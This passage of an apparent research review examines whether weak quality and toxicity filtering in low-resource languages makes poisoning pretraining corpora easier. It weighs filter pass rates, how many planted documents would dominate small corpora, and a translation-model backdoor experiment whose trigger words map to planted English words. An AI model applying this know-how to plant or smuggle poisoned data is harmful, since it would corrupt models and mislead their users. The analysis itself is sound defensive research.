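Most of the pairs have few documents. Russian has 699 million, but only 203 pairs have at least 10,000, 474 have more than 1,000, and 1,226 have more than 100. The other 642 have 100 or fewer. In 1,320 pairs, or 70%, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible sites.

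In any of those 642 corpora, 250 planted documents would outnumber all the others. Their effect on a model would depend on how often training samples each language. A developer who looked would easily notice them, because a corpus of forty Bible chapters would suddenly contain hundreds of pages from other sources.

### Trained classifiers for languages without labeled data

A trained quality classifier needs examples of good text, and for most languages nobody has collected any. FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered version of FineWeb2, had separate classifiers for only 20 languages. Two papers from 2026 try to extend this kind of filter to many more. Both start with an encoder, a model that turns a page into a list of numbers called an embedding. A multilingual encoder tends to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, even when they are in different languages. The researchers then train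 a small neural network to predict quality from the embedding, hoping that what it learns in one language will work in others.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on many languages. Their good examples came from exam questions, instruction data and material based on Wikipedia. For bad examples, they drew random documents from FineWeb2, assuming most were noise. They used 100,000 good examples per language where they could, and if a language had fewer, they repeated its examples up to three times.

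To test the pooled classifier, the team trained billion-parameter models on the text it selected in French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. In Spanish, average benchmark accuracy was 36.4% without a classifier, 37.5% with one trained only for Spanish, and 38.6% with the pooled one. Accuracy also improved in Chinese. In French, the pooled classifier did slightly worse than the French one (40.6% against 40.9%) until the team kept 15% of the text instead of 10%. In Arabic, it gained half a point, hardly more than the 0.3 points that scores moved when the team changed the random sample of training examples. All four languages have plenty of text by the standards of FineWeb2.

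The same team also tested classifiers trained without French examples on French text. One was trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and the model trained on the text it selected scored 41.5%, against 40.9% with the classifier trained on French. The difference is within the 0.8 points of noise they measured for French, so the Nordic classifier roughly matched the French one. This is weaker evidence that the method would work for a language like Dagbani, because the encoder had been trained on a great deal of French. Turki and colleagues also warn that the classifiers may be detecting formatting that their good examples share across languages, such as Wikipedia's layout, rather than quality.

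*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need good examples in each language. The team took a random 0.1% of the documents in FineWeb2's 100 largest languages, about 5 million, and had a language model translate them into English. Existing English classifiers scored the translations. The team trained a small network to predict each score from the embedding of the original, untranslated document. They also added about a million English documents. For most experiments, they used an encoder that supports more than 1,800 language-script pairs.

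The translated classifiers did about as well as the pooled one. For billion-parameter models trained on English and 20 other languages, average accuracy was 38.5% without a trained classifier, 41.2% with the pooled one, and 41.4% with the better of the two translated ones. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 52.9%, 53.4% and 53.4%. The gains were smaller because the filtered text came only at the end of a very long training run. For the smaller models, even filtering with a version of the network trained only on English documents gave much better results than using no classifier.

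Sabolčec and colleagues tested the classifier in two ways on languages missing from its training data. First, they had a language model write encyclopedia articles in eight languages, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque, and compared the classifier's scores for these articles with its scores for ordinary web pages. The articles scored higher even in languages the classifier had not trained on, although its scores for both were lower in those languages. Second, they compared the classifier's scores with ratings by three large language models in languages outside the largest 100. The scores and ratings agreed to some extent in all but two cases, each involving only one of the three models.

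This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. No speakers of these languages rated the pages, and it isn't clear how well the three models read them. The researchers chose this check partly because few models can write in such languages. They also didn't train a separate model on any one of these languages to test whether the selected text was better training data.

### Does a weaker quality filter make poisoning easier?

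Clumsy poisoned text is probably more likely to get through in languages that lack a quality classifier. An English classifier that keeps the best 10% of pages will usually discard machine-written spam. The same spam in a language without a classifier only has to pass simple rules, which may be poorly tuned.

An attacker who writes well gains much less. A fluent article has normal punctuation and little repetition, so it should pass the simple rules in any language where the rules have sensible limits. FineWeb2, like FineWeb, has no toxicity classifier, so neither pipeline would check a planted article for harmful content. If the article passes in both languages, the ratio $s_L/s_E$ is about 1.

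Trained classifiers are harder to pass, but they give high scores to a certain style and subject. Turki and colleagues examined the French pages whose rank changed most between classifiers. With a classifier trained on other Romance languages, a psalm rose from about 333 millionth place to 83 thousandth and a competent report on a sprinter's race fell by 304 million places, though neither change had to do with whether the text was true or safe.

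Neither group tested planted text. The closest test, by Turki and colleagues, used 10,000 passages of grammatical nonsense in each of three languages. They ran it after the French-only classifier gave a French page about "a bottle of life" a score of 0.996 out of 1, while the pooled classifier gave it 0.02. The pooled classifier was better at rejecting the nonsense in French and slightly better in Spanish, but not in Chinese. So whether fluent nonsense gets through depends on both the language and the classifier. Poisoned text that makes sense would presumably be even harder to reject.

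Quality filters can also remove harmful text as a side effect, which makes a better case that low-resource languages are a weak point. *Apertus* did not run its toxicity filter on two English datasets because classifiers had already selected them for educational content. That seems reasonable for abuse, which rarely resembles educational text. If an English quality filter removes most abusive pages and a small language has no such filter, abusive poison would survive more often in the small language. Sabolčec and colleagues suggest extending their translation method to toxicity in future work.

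A language without a quality filter can also be harder to poison if its documents are randomly sampled, as they were for the first Apertus model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the pooled classifier to keep the best 10% of documents in each of the 100 languages with the most text. For the remaining languages it keeps a 10% sample, presumably at random. An attacker who needed 250 fluent pages in one of those samples would therefore have to plant about 2,500.

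Keeping the top 10% of each language also means that a page is ranked only against others with the same language label. If most of those are misidentified junk, a fluent page should rank near the top. If they are mainly scripture and encyclopedia articles, as in much of FineWeb2, ranking high is harder, because these classifiers favor that kind of text. Neither paper measured this effect in small languages.

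### The cost of leaving languages out

A developer can keep attackers from exploiting weak filtering in some languages by dropping every language that the filters handle badly. This may add little security against fluent poisoned text, which could pass the filters in English too.

Penedo and colleagues note that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers often serve only the few with the most text. They argue that this leaves most of the world's population unable to use the best models in their native language. They give no figures for this claim, and the number of people affected depends on how well a model must work in a language to count as usable.

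The harm from dropping a language also varies a lot. Dropping Swahili would remove 1.2 million documents and make models worse for up to 200 million people. Dropping a language represented by only forty Bible chapters would remove very little useful training data, though its speakers would lose what small chance they had of getting a model that works in their language. Instead of dropping a corpus that small, the developer could have one person who reads the language check all of it in a few days, if they can find someone.

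Strict filters also remove genuine text, though they don't exclude a language outright. The word list for Moroccan Arabic removed about 4 of the 35 genuine documents in the audit, from a language that had few to begin with. Standards borrowed from English may also favor the wrong text. Sabolčec and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter models on cultural knowledge from around the world. The model scored 61.6% when the classifier used to filter its training data had learned from many languages, and 59.3% when the classifier had learned from English alone.

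Better filters for a language would reduce both problems, and people who know the language seem to be good at building them. In some of the languages that Penedo and colleagues tested, models trained on datasets made for that language alone, often by native speakers, outperformed models trained on FineWeb2.

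## How well toxicity filters work outside English

Toxicity filters are meant to remove abusive pages, though an English quality filter may also do so as a side effect. Developers build toxicity filters by matching pages against a list of offensive words, training a classifier on examples that people have labeled as toxic or harmless, or translating the text into English and running an English classifier on the translation.

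Toxicity detection methods are used for two different jobs. Before pretraining, a training-data filter selects which web pages the model will learn from. A guard blocks harmful requests to a finished model and harmful answers from it. *IndicGuard* (2026), for example, describes a guard for Indian languages built from machine translations of English safety data. Only a training-data filter can keep poisoned text out of a corpus, but most published tests use short comments, social media posts or chatbot prompts. These tests are therefore better evidence about guards and comment moderation than about filters for whole web pages.

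### Word lists

Word lists cover far more languages than classifiers do, because making one only takes a speaker of the language to write down offensive words for a program to search for. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's translation system NLLB, describes lists for 200 languages, with an average of 271 entries and a median of 143. Most began as translations of an English list, so they are worse at covering insults that have no English equivalent.

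The NLLB team tested the lists on English text and on translations of it. The F1 score was 66.8% in English and 61.6% in French. On average, the lists did better than chance in low-resource languages but clearly worse than in high-resource ones. Scores were lowest for Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi, partly because the program did not always split text in their scripts into words correctly. Some of the gap may also come from the translations.

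Word lists also flag a lot of harmless text. In *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) tried the NLLB lists on sentence pairs for training translation systems, to find pairs with toxic words on only one side. In 40 languages, including English, this flagged more than 3% of the text. Much of the flagged Chinese and Korean text really was pornographic, but in most other languages the listed words also had innocent meanings. In some languages, such as Indonesian and Urdu, the data included text from the Qur'an, and the lists included words like "mercy" and "purity". The team found the filter unusable in most cases.

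Even the toxicity lists for large languages are imprecise. *MuTox* (2024) reports that 110 entries on the English list matched something in its speech data, but only 59 of them correctly identified toxicity in more than 40% of their matches. For Spanish, 110 of 187 matching entries passed that threshold.

For poisoning, missed text matters more than false alarms. A word list cannot catch abuse that uses no listed word, which *ReSeTOX* (2023) describes as a huge shortcoming of the method. It also misses listed words written in another script. Many people type Indian languages in Latin letters, and *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) added a romanized version of its list to filter text in 17 languages.

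### Multilingual classifiers

A classifier can use context as well as single words, but it needs labeled examples, which are scarce in most languages. Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues (2025) note in *UnityAI-Guard* that Perspective API, a popular toxicity-scoring service, covers 17 languages, but the only Indian ones are Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, covers eight languages, of which only Hindi is Indian. Beniwal and colleagues trained classifiers for seven languages of the subcontinent to help fill this gap.

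*Apertus* uses nine toxicity classifiers, one each for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. Each is a small network trained to separate toxic documents from harmless ones using embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. Toxic examples were scarce even in these languages, so the team counted a text as toxic if it scored above zero in any category of harm, and discarded harmless examples until the two groups were equal in size.

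A multilingual encoder can score text in languages for which it has no labeled examples. One public classifier supports 102 languages, although it learned to detect toxicity from Jigsaw, a collection of English comments. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* that this transfer is uneven across scripts, dialects and languages with little pretraining text. Detection is less reliable when a sentence mixes two languages. Classifiers also reproduce their annotators' biases, so they may flag dialect or reclaimed slurs. The survey does not calculate an average performance gap between English and low-resource languages. Datasets define toxicity differently, so a classifier's lower score in one language may partly reflect a harder test.

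### Translating into English first

The third method needs no toxicity data in the original language, but it needs good translation. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten benchmarks in 17 languages. The benchmarks contain text that people wrote and labeled, mostly online comments and social media posts, with 500 to 21,000 samples per language.

The team measured how well each method separates toxic from harmless text using a score called AUC. If $T$ is a random toxic text and $H$ a random harmless one, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the toxic one the higher score:

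$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}(T) > \text{score}(H))$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The main comparison was between translating the text before classifying it and classifying the original text with a model that had not been trained on the same dataset. A developer with no labeled examples of the text to be filtered is usually in this position. The table shows the best result for each method, with languages ordered from least to most text in FineWeb2.

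| Language | Original text | Translated first |
|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 |
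| German | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Translation did better in 13 of these 16 languages. It lost in Arabic and Hindi and tied in Hebrew. (The seventeenth language, Amharic, had no classifier that met the condition.)

In the first six rows, even the best combination of tools scored below 0.5, roughly the score expected from chance. This looks more like a problem with the labels or the scoring, or a definition of abuse very different from the one the classifiers had learned, than like weak detection. Five of the six languages come from the same dataset, which makes a shared cause more likely. Leaving out these six strengthens the result for translation, which does better in nine of the remaining ten languages, but it also excludes the languages with the least text, which matter most here.

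The comparison is also somewhat biased toward translation, because Bell and colleagues picked the best combination for each language after seeing the scores, and translation offered more combinations. When they used the same classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. But it beat classifiers trained on the same dataset in only three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish), so labeled examples in the original language are still worth having.

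Translation helped more when it was of higher quality and when the language had more text available. Bell and colleagues warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Amharic seems to be an exception, with a score of 0.99 after translation and 0.88 without it, but it is one language with 1,501 samples. It also has about 280,000 documents in FineWeb2, far more than most languages there. The study therefore gives little evidence of how well translation would work for most languages in the corpus.

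Chatbot-style models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, and a classifier given the refusal instead of a translation would probably rate the text as harmless. Bell and colleagues found that extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language they tested, but it improved detection mainly in high-resource ones. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to judge toxicity directly. In six of seven low-resource languages, it did worse than an ordinary classifier working on translations. Newer models would probably do better, but translating or judging billions of pages would be expensive. Training a small network on scores from a translated sample, as Sabolčec and colleagues did for quality, would cost much less.

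### What developers say about filtering pretraining text

Little is publicly known about toxicity filtering, even for English. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, examined 55 technical reports on English language models. They list four models or model families that used a toxicity classifier, and ten, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no filtering of harmful text. Recent reports tend to disclose less than those from a few years earlier. The developers of these models may well filter harmful text in many languages, but outsiders can't check.

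The builders of open multilingual corpora disclose more, and they often describe filtering with a list of banned websites. FineWeb2 and the second HPLT release both use such lists to remove adult sites, the latter described by Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies*. HPLT's list, UT1, has about 3.7 million adult entries, and schools commonly use it to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Neither pipeline description includes a toxicity classifier that checks the text of the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives two reasons for filtering by address alone: classifiers remove too much text from minorities, and word lists remove too much legal and medical text.

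Blocking pages by address requires no tools for the page's language, and for pornography it seems to work about equally well in some very different languages. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), speakers of 23 languages checked samples of the third release. The estimated share of pornographic documents was 0% to 2% in English, 0% to 3% in Yoruba and 2% to 7% in Norwegian Bokmål. However, the speakers did not check for hate speech or other abuse. A list of adult sites also won't block abusive comments on news sites or planted pages on unlisted sites.

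Some developers have made their own word lists:

- Kudugunta and colleagues wrote one for Chinese pornography after finding a lot of it in their crawl. It removed 17% of the Chinese documents and 56% of the data by file size.
- *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) describes combining a list by annotators in 17 languages with the NLLB lists. Filtering with the result cut a corpus of mostly Indian languages from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens. That is nearly 10% of the text, so it probably removed a good deal of harmless material too.
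- The developers of *IndicLLMSuite* (2024) removed a document only if listed words made up a large share of it, which should reduce the damage from a single bad entry.

Trained classifiers are rarer. Apertus has nine, all for languages with plenty of text, and its developers left languages outside the top 20 unfiltered because the amount of available text drops off so quickly. Teuken-7B's developers first removed harmful content from the European model's training data using rules and scores from a small language model. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports that the resulting model was still more toxic than they wanted, so they added a trained adult-content filter for the last two trillion tokens. Toxicity fell after this and later fine-tuning, but they measured it only in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish.

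The NLLB team tested toxicity filtering in low-resource languages, though for translation data. They trained systems with and without a set of filters that included a toxicity filter, then counted the toxic words that the systems added to their translations. With the filters, the count fell from 33 to 22 for translation from English into Samoan, barely changed for Twi (138 to 136), and rose from 14 to 22 for Venetian. The team used its own word lists, so the counts leave out any toxic words not on those lists.

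No published test seems to compare how often the same toxic web page passes a pretraining filter in English and in a low-resource language. For English, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a classifier trained on web pages that finds 81% of toxic text with a precision of 88%, judged against labels from another automated system. If a developer ran it on English pages and had no toxicity filter for Yoruba, about 19% of toxic English pages and all toxic Yoruba pages would pass this step, so the ratio $s_L/s_E$ would be about 5. The ratio would be 1 with the FineWeb and FineWeb2 recipes, which have no toxicity classifier.

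The result also depends heavily on which English filter the developer chooses. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on English web text that mentioned people by name. The word list used for C4 removed 1.6% to 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group, while Perspective API removed about 0.1%.

### Poison that does not read as toxic

Even a good toxicity filter catches only poisoned text that reads as toxic. A polite false claim about a car maker would pass the filter as easily in English as in Swahili, so writing it in Swahili would not help an attacker at this step.

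Tests on real anti-AI text also suggest that filters other than toxicity filters remove much of it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports running output from Iocaine, a tool that feeds nonsense to AI crawlers, through several English pipelines. In the DCLM-Baseline pipeline, language identification removed 93.9% of it and simple quality rules removed the rest. Both steps removed it for its format rather than any harm it might do. C4's word list rejected about half the pages in another test set because they discussed sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology.

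English filters are an imperfect standard of comparison even for text that reads as toxic, since the classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* missed nearly a fifth of it.

Toxicity filters matter more when the attacker wants the model itself to produce abuse, because the poisoned text then usually has to contain abuse. The attacker could then benefit from using a language that has no filter. But if the behavior carried over to English, an English guard on the finished model might still block the abusive answers.

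## What has already entered corpora in small languages

Most of the bad text that audits find in published corpora got there by accident. Some comes from people who publish in bulk to make money, and their pages are more like what a poisoner would write.

### The audit of 205 corpora

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the largest manual check, examined 205 language-specific corpora from five public datasets. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, hold ordinary text for training language models, and the other three hold sentence pairs for training translation systems. The 51 volunteers were proficient in about 70 languages between them, and used dictionaries and web searches for languages they didn't know. For each corpus, a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each one as correct, in the wrong language, not language at all or, for pairs, wrongly translated.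 The team asked volunteers to be forgiving, so the true quality is probably lower than the results suggest.

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. The table gives the share of correct lines first with every language counted equally, then with each weighted by the size of its corpus. The last column is the rank correlation between corpus size and quality, which would be 1 if a larger corpus were always better.

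| Dataset | Correct, languages equal | Correct, weighted by size | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 87% | 99% | 0.37 |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% | 0.66 |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% | 0.43 |
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% | 0.53 |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% | 0.49 |

In mC4, an average of 16% of the lines were in the wrong language and 11% were not language. Much of the Shona corpus, for example, was really Kinyarwanda. Size was only a rough guide to quality. CCAligned had more than a million pairs each for Javanese and Tagalog, but only 5% and 13% of the samples were correct. Its smaller Urdu corpus scored 100%, while the corpus for Urdu in Latin letters scored 0.5%. (The team deliberately included the smallest corpora in each dataset, so the averages don't describe all the languages in it.)

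The gap between the two "correct" columns helps explain why few people had noticed. More than 63% of the lines in mC4 come from its eight largest languages, all of which were nearly perfect. Developers also tested their corpora mainly in larger languages. mT5, a model trained on mC4, beat other multilingual models on a standard set of benchmarks, so nobody had a reason to check the Shona text.

Most of these errors would be no use to an attacker. Broken characters in a corpus are poor evidence that a persuasive paragraph would get through. The figures for pornography are more relevant, because mC4's developers tried to remove it by dropping pages that contained a listed bad word. OSCAR's developers used only language identification and deduplication. In mC4, 0.36% of lines were pornographic when every language counted equally and 0.08% when languages were weighted by size, so pornography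 was more common in the smaller corpora. In OSCAR, the equal-weight figure was 0.48% and the size-weighted figure was higher, at 1.63%. This difference is only weak evidence that mC4's word list worked better in large languages, because the mC4 average rests on roughly twenty lines and a few pornographic lines in the English sample could account for OSCAR's 1.63%.

### Have newer corpora improved?

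Later audits cover far fewer languages but find the same kinds of error. In *MC²*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) checked corpora for minority languages in China. The Uyghur part of CulturaX, a cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR, contains text from 654 websites. They went through these by hand, sorted the text by site, and found that 16% of it was Kazakh or Arabic. In OSCAR the figure was 33%, so the cleaning may have helped, but much of the text in the wrong language remained. Caswell and colleagues had reported a similar mix-up in their 2020 crawl. In a sample of 100 Tibetan pages from CulturaX, 42 still had headers or footers.

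Zhang and colleagues then built their own corpus by listing good websites for each language and crawling only those. This would also keep out pages planted on any other site. The method is practical for Tibetan or Uyghur because those languages have few websites.

Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers, is one of the few languages that researchers have audited repeatedly. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, had a native speaker label 100 random examples from each available corpus, using the categories from the 2021 audit. These are the results for four of the corpora scraped from the web:

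| Corpus | Entries | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (pairs with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Most of the wrong-language text in HPLT 3.0, the newest of the four corpora, was in neighboring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. The text in CulturaX was in the right language, but nearly all of it was Wikipedia stubs about towns and public transport stations that a bot had written from templates, so a model could learn almost nothing from it.

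Bad data can remain in a corpus after an audit exposes it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 12% of WikiMatrix's English-Lombard pairs were usable. About five years later, Signoroni and Rychlý sampled the same dataset and got 25%. Both teams examined the first release, which was still available to download, so the difference probably comes from the samples and the annotators.

### Machine-translated web pages

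None of the text described so far had to be persuasive or even coherent. Machine-translated articles are more like poisoned text in this respect, because somebody chose to publish them for people to read.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how common machine translations are online. They started with an existing public collection of translated sentence pairs, extracted from Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020, and merged pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if "hello" is paired with "hola" in one place and with "olá" in another, the three form one set. The merged collection contains 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

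Of the sentences that had at least one translation, 57.1% belonged to sets covering three or more languages. In the crawl as a whole, 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had at least one translation. Sentences in smaller languages tended to be in bigger sets. The average set covered 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect. An automatic quality score fell from 74.5 for sets of two languages to 68.3 for sets of eight or more, which suggests that the larger sets were not produced by paid human translators. Thompson and colleagues measured this only in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The developers of ParaCrawl also told them that simple rules for detecting common translation plug-ins removed most of ParaCrawl's sentence pairs in low-resource languages that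 machine translation supports.

Thompson and colleagues conclude from this that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. That seems plausible, but they couldn't calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest of their 90 languages, and they don't expect the pattern to hold for languages without a translation tool.

Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 English sentences from the biggest sets, all in the conversation and opinion category, to see where the text came from. Most came from low-effort articles on subjects like tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written in English and were probably translated for advertising revenue. So by early 2020, before ChatGPT existed, publishers with no special interest in a small language were already filling part of its web with text that crawlers collected. In Graf and colleagues'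 terms, this is good evidence that such pages are easy to place and that crawlers capture them. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because Thompson and colleagues were not counting text that had passed a pipeline's quality filters.

### Small Wikipedia editions

Bad text in a small Wikipedia edition can do more damage than the same text elsewhere. Wikipedia and Bible sites supply most of the documents for many languages in FineWeb2. Developers also build filters from Wikipedia text, which is how English words got onto the Dagbani stop-word list.

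Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran standard web-cleaning steps on every Wikipedia edition except English. They removed characters in the wrong script, then identical articles, then near-copies, which cut 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact copies, many containing only the Yoruba word for "reference". The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles. An earlier estimate was that bots had written 99% of that edition, and removing near-copies alone cut 80% of its articles.

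The smallest languages did not always have the worst editions. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived cleaning, and 113 editions in the lowest-resourced languages reached the top tier. The researchers take this as a sign of dedicated moderators.

Removing duplicates doesn't catch a page pasted in from a translation tool. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), an article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the longer pages contained some machine-translated text.

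Greenlandic is the extreme case. MIT Technology Review reports that Kenneth Wehr began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years before the article appeared, and started by deleting almost everything. The Wikimedia Language Committee later agreed to close the edition. According to its statement, reposted as *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two of the roughly 60,000 Greenlandic speakers had contributed in twenty years, most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation tools had often produced nonsense. Closing the edition doesn't remove its articles from corpora that developers have already downloaded.

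The number of people watching an edition probably matters more to an attacker than the quality of its translations. If one newcomer could delete most of an edition, one person could presumably have written most of it too. Someone has to read and check a page to catch a false statement. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes how an editor, Ilyas Lebleu, looked up a book cited in an AI-assisted draft about a French family and found that the cited page didn't mention the family. The Greenlandic edition had one active administrator to do all of this checking.

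Poor articles seem to have only a modest effect on models. Tatariya and colleagues trained pairs of very small models in 50 languages, one on the raw Wikipedia and one on the cleaned version, and tested how well they sorted texts by topic. Most scores moved by less than five points in either direction. Cleaning raised the Cebuano score by 12 points. It lowered the score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, by the same amount, probably because it removed more than half of an edition that had only 13,000 articles. But these tests measured usefulness, and a model could do equally well on them after learning something harmful. The repeated stubs about towns were also not written to teach a model anything.

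### A content farm that passed the filters

The clearest example of bulk-published text that passed through a modern filtering pipeline is in Slovak. Slovak has five million speakers and 26.5 million documents in FineWeb2, so it isn't a low-resource language by most standards, but its corpus went through the same pipeline as the much smaller corpora.

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave an AI agent read-only search tools and asked it to look for systematic faults in this corpus, without telling it what kind. A native speaker then labeled samples of what it found, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which. In all three runs, the agent found the same machine-generated content farm, spread over 2,851 addresses on two free hosting services. The farm accounts for 1,408,437 documents, or 5.3% of the corpus and 12.3% of its words. The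 speaker judged 2 of 25 random documents to be junk or not Slovak, compared with 14 of 19 sampled farm pages, so some of the farm's 1.4 million documents may be harmless.

The farm is almost absent from crawls before 2022. It grew quickly from late that year and made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023. By the dataset's last crawl, in 2024, its share had fallen to 0.4%. So one source can supply more than a third of a language's new text for a while and then largely disappear, but its pages remain in every corpus built from those crawls.

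Stricter filter settings would not have helped. The language classifier gave the farm's pages an average confidence of 0.98, and the pages had no near-copies for deduplication to remove. Šuppa and colleagues tried a much stricter combination of rules, which required a confidence of at least 0.9, almost no duplication, and agreement from three other language identification tools. Under these rules, 86.6% of the farm's pages would still pass, compared with 52% of all other documents, so the farm's share of the corpus would rise from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

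The agent also found pornographic spam, which peaked around 2020 and made up about 0.4% of the documents. All of it matched at least three entries on a profanity list, so a simple word filter would have removed it. FineWeb2's pipeline does not apply one to page text.

The agent also found a group of health sites that it judged to be machine-translated. The speaker rejected only 1 of 14 sampled pages. Most of those labels date from before the team clarified what counted as junk, but the result suggests that a reader checking individual pages may accept fluent machine-made text as readily as a filter does.

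The content farm is good evidence that fluent text produced in bulk can get through a multilingual pipeline. It doesn't show that Slovak is an easier route than English, because the audit covered no English text. Šuppa and colleagues also didn't train any models, so the farm's effect on a model's behavior is unknown.

The farm was easy to find by sampling. A random sample of 300 documents contains about 16 of its pages, and a language model identified the farm by reading such a sample, for $1.22. A small poisoning attempt would be much harder to find this way. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among the 26.5 million, a random sample of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. In a corpus of 10,000 documents with the same 250 planted, a sample of that size would include seven or eight on average, but the reader would still have to recognize them as poison.

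## A machine-translation experiment that tested both filtering and transfer

An audit that finds bad text in a corpus doesn't show what a model would learn from it. Wang and colleagues added poisoned text to Malay–Javanese translation data, checked whether common filters would remove it, and looked for its effects on a trained model's translations from Indonesian into English.

### Languages, data and training

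A multilingual translation system is a single model that translates between any two of its languages. Wang and colleagues used English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil, which gives 30 translation directions. Their clean data, from a 2021 translation competition, contained 98.78 million sentence pairs. More than half, 54.08 million, were Indonesian–English. Malay–Javanese had 0.43 million, and Tamil–Javanese, the smallest, had 0.07 million.

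The team trained some models from scratch. The others started from M2M-100, a public model that already translates between 100 languages, and were trained further on the new data, including the poisoned examples.

Each backdoor linked a trigger, usually a Malay or Indonesian word, to an English word or phrase that the attacker wants in the translation. *Pentas*, for example, means "stage" in both languages, and the poisoned model was supposed to translate it as "orphan". Another backdoor turned "Einstein" into "Dopey Einstein". The main test used eight backdoors, all in the same model to save computing time, and three kinds of altered pair:

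- inserted words, where the trigger and the planted word appear in an otherwise unrelated sentence pair;
- replaced translations, where the planted word stands in for the trigger's correct translation;
- wrong-language pairs, which are altered Indonesian–English pairs filed as Malay–Javanese.

### What the filters removed

The first filter, a fastText language-identification tool that covers 176 languages, scored each pair by the probability it assigned to the correct language on each side. The second used embeddings from LASER, a multilingual encoder, to score how close the two halves of a pair are in meaning. For each filter, the team discarded the lowest-scoring 20% of pairs and counted how much of the poison remained.

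| Kind of pair | Left after LID | Left after similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 76% | 91% |
| Replaced translations | 99.9% | 97% |
| Wrong-language pairs | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| Clean pairs | 80% | 80% |

The last row follows from the design of the test, since discarding a fifth of the data leaves about 80% of the clean pairs. That figure is the baseline for the others. The filter let through 76% of the poison, so it removed poison at only a slightly higher rate than clean text. It removed 49% of the wrong-language pairs, about two and a half times the rate for clean pairs. Wang and colleagues accept that this kind of poison is easy to filter and therefore less practical.

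Replaced translations passed the filter more often than clean text did. The team had altered sentences written by GPT-3.5, which were simpler and better than the real Malay–Javanese data. Several of the paper's real examples are fragments of software menus. A filter that drops the bottom fifth ranks each pair against the rest of the corpus, so well-written poisoned pairs are more likely to pass when the other pairs are poor.

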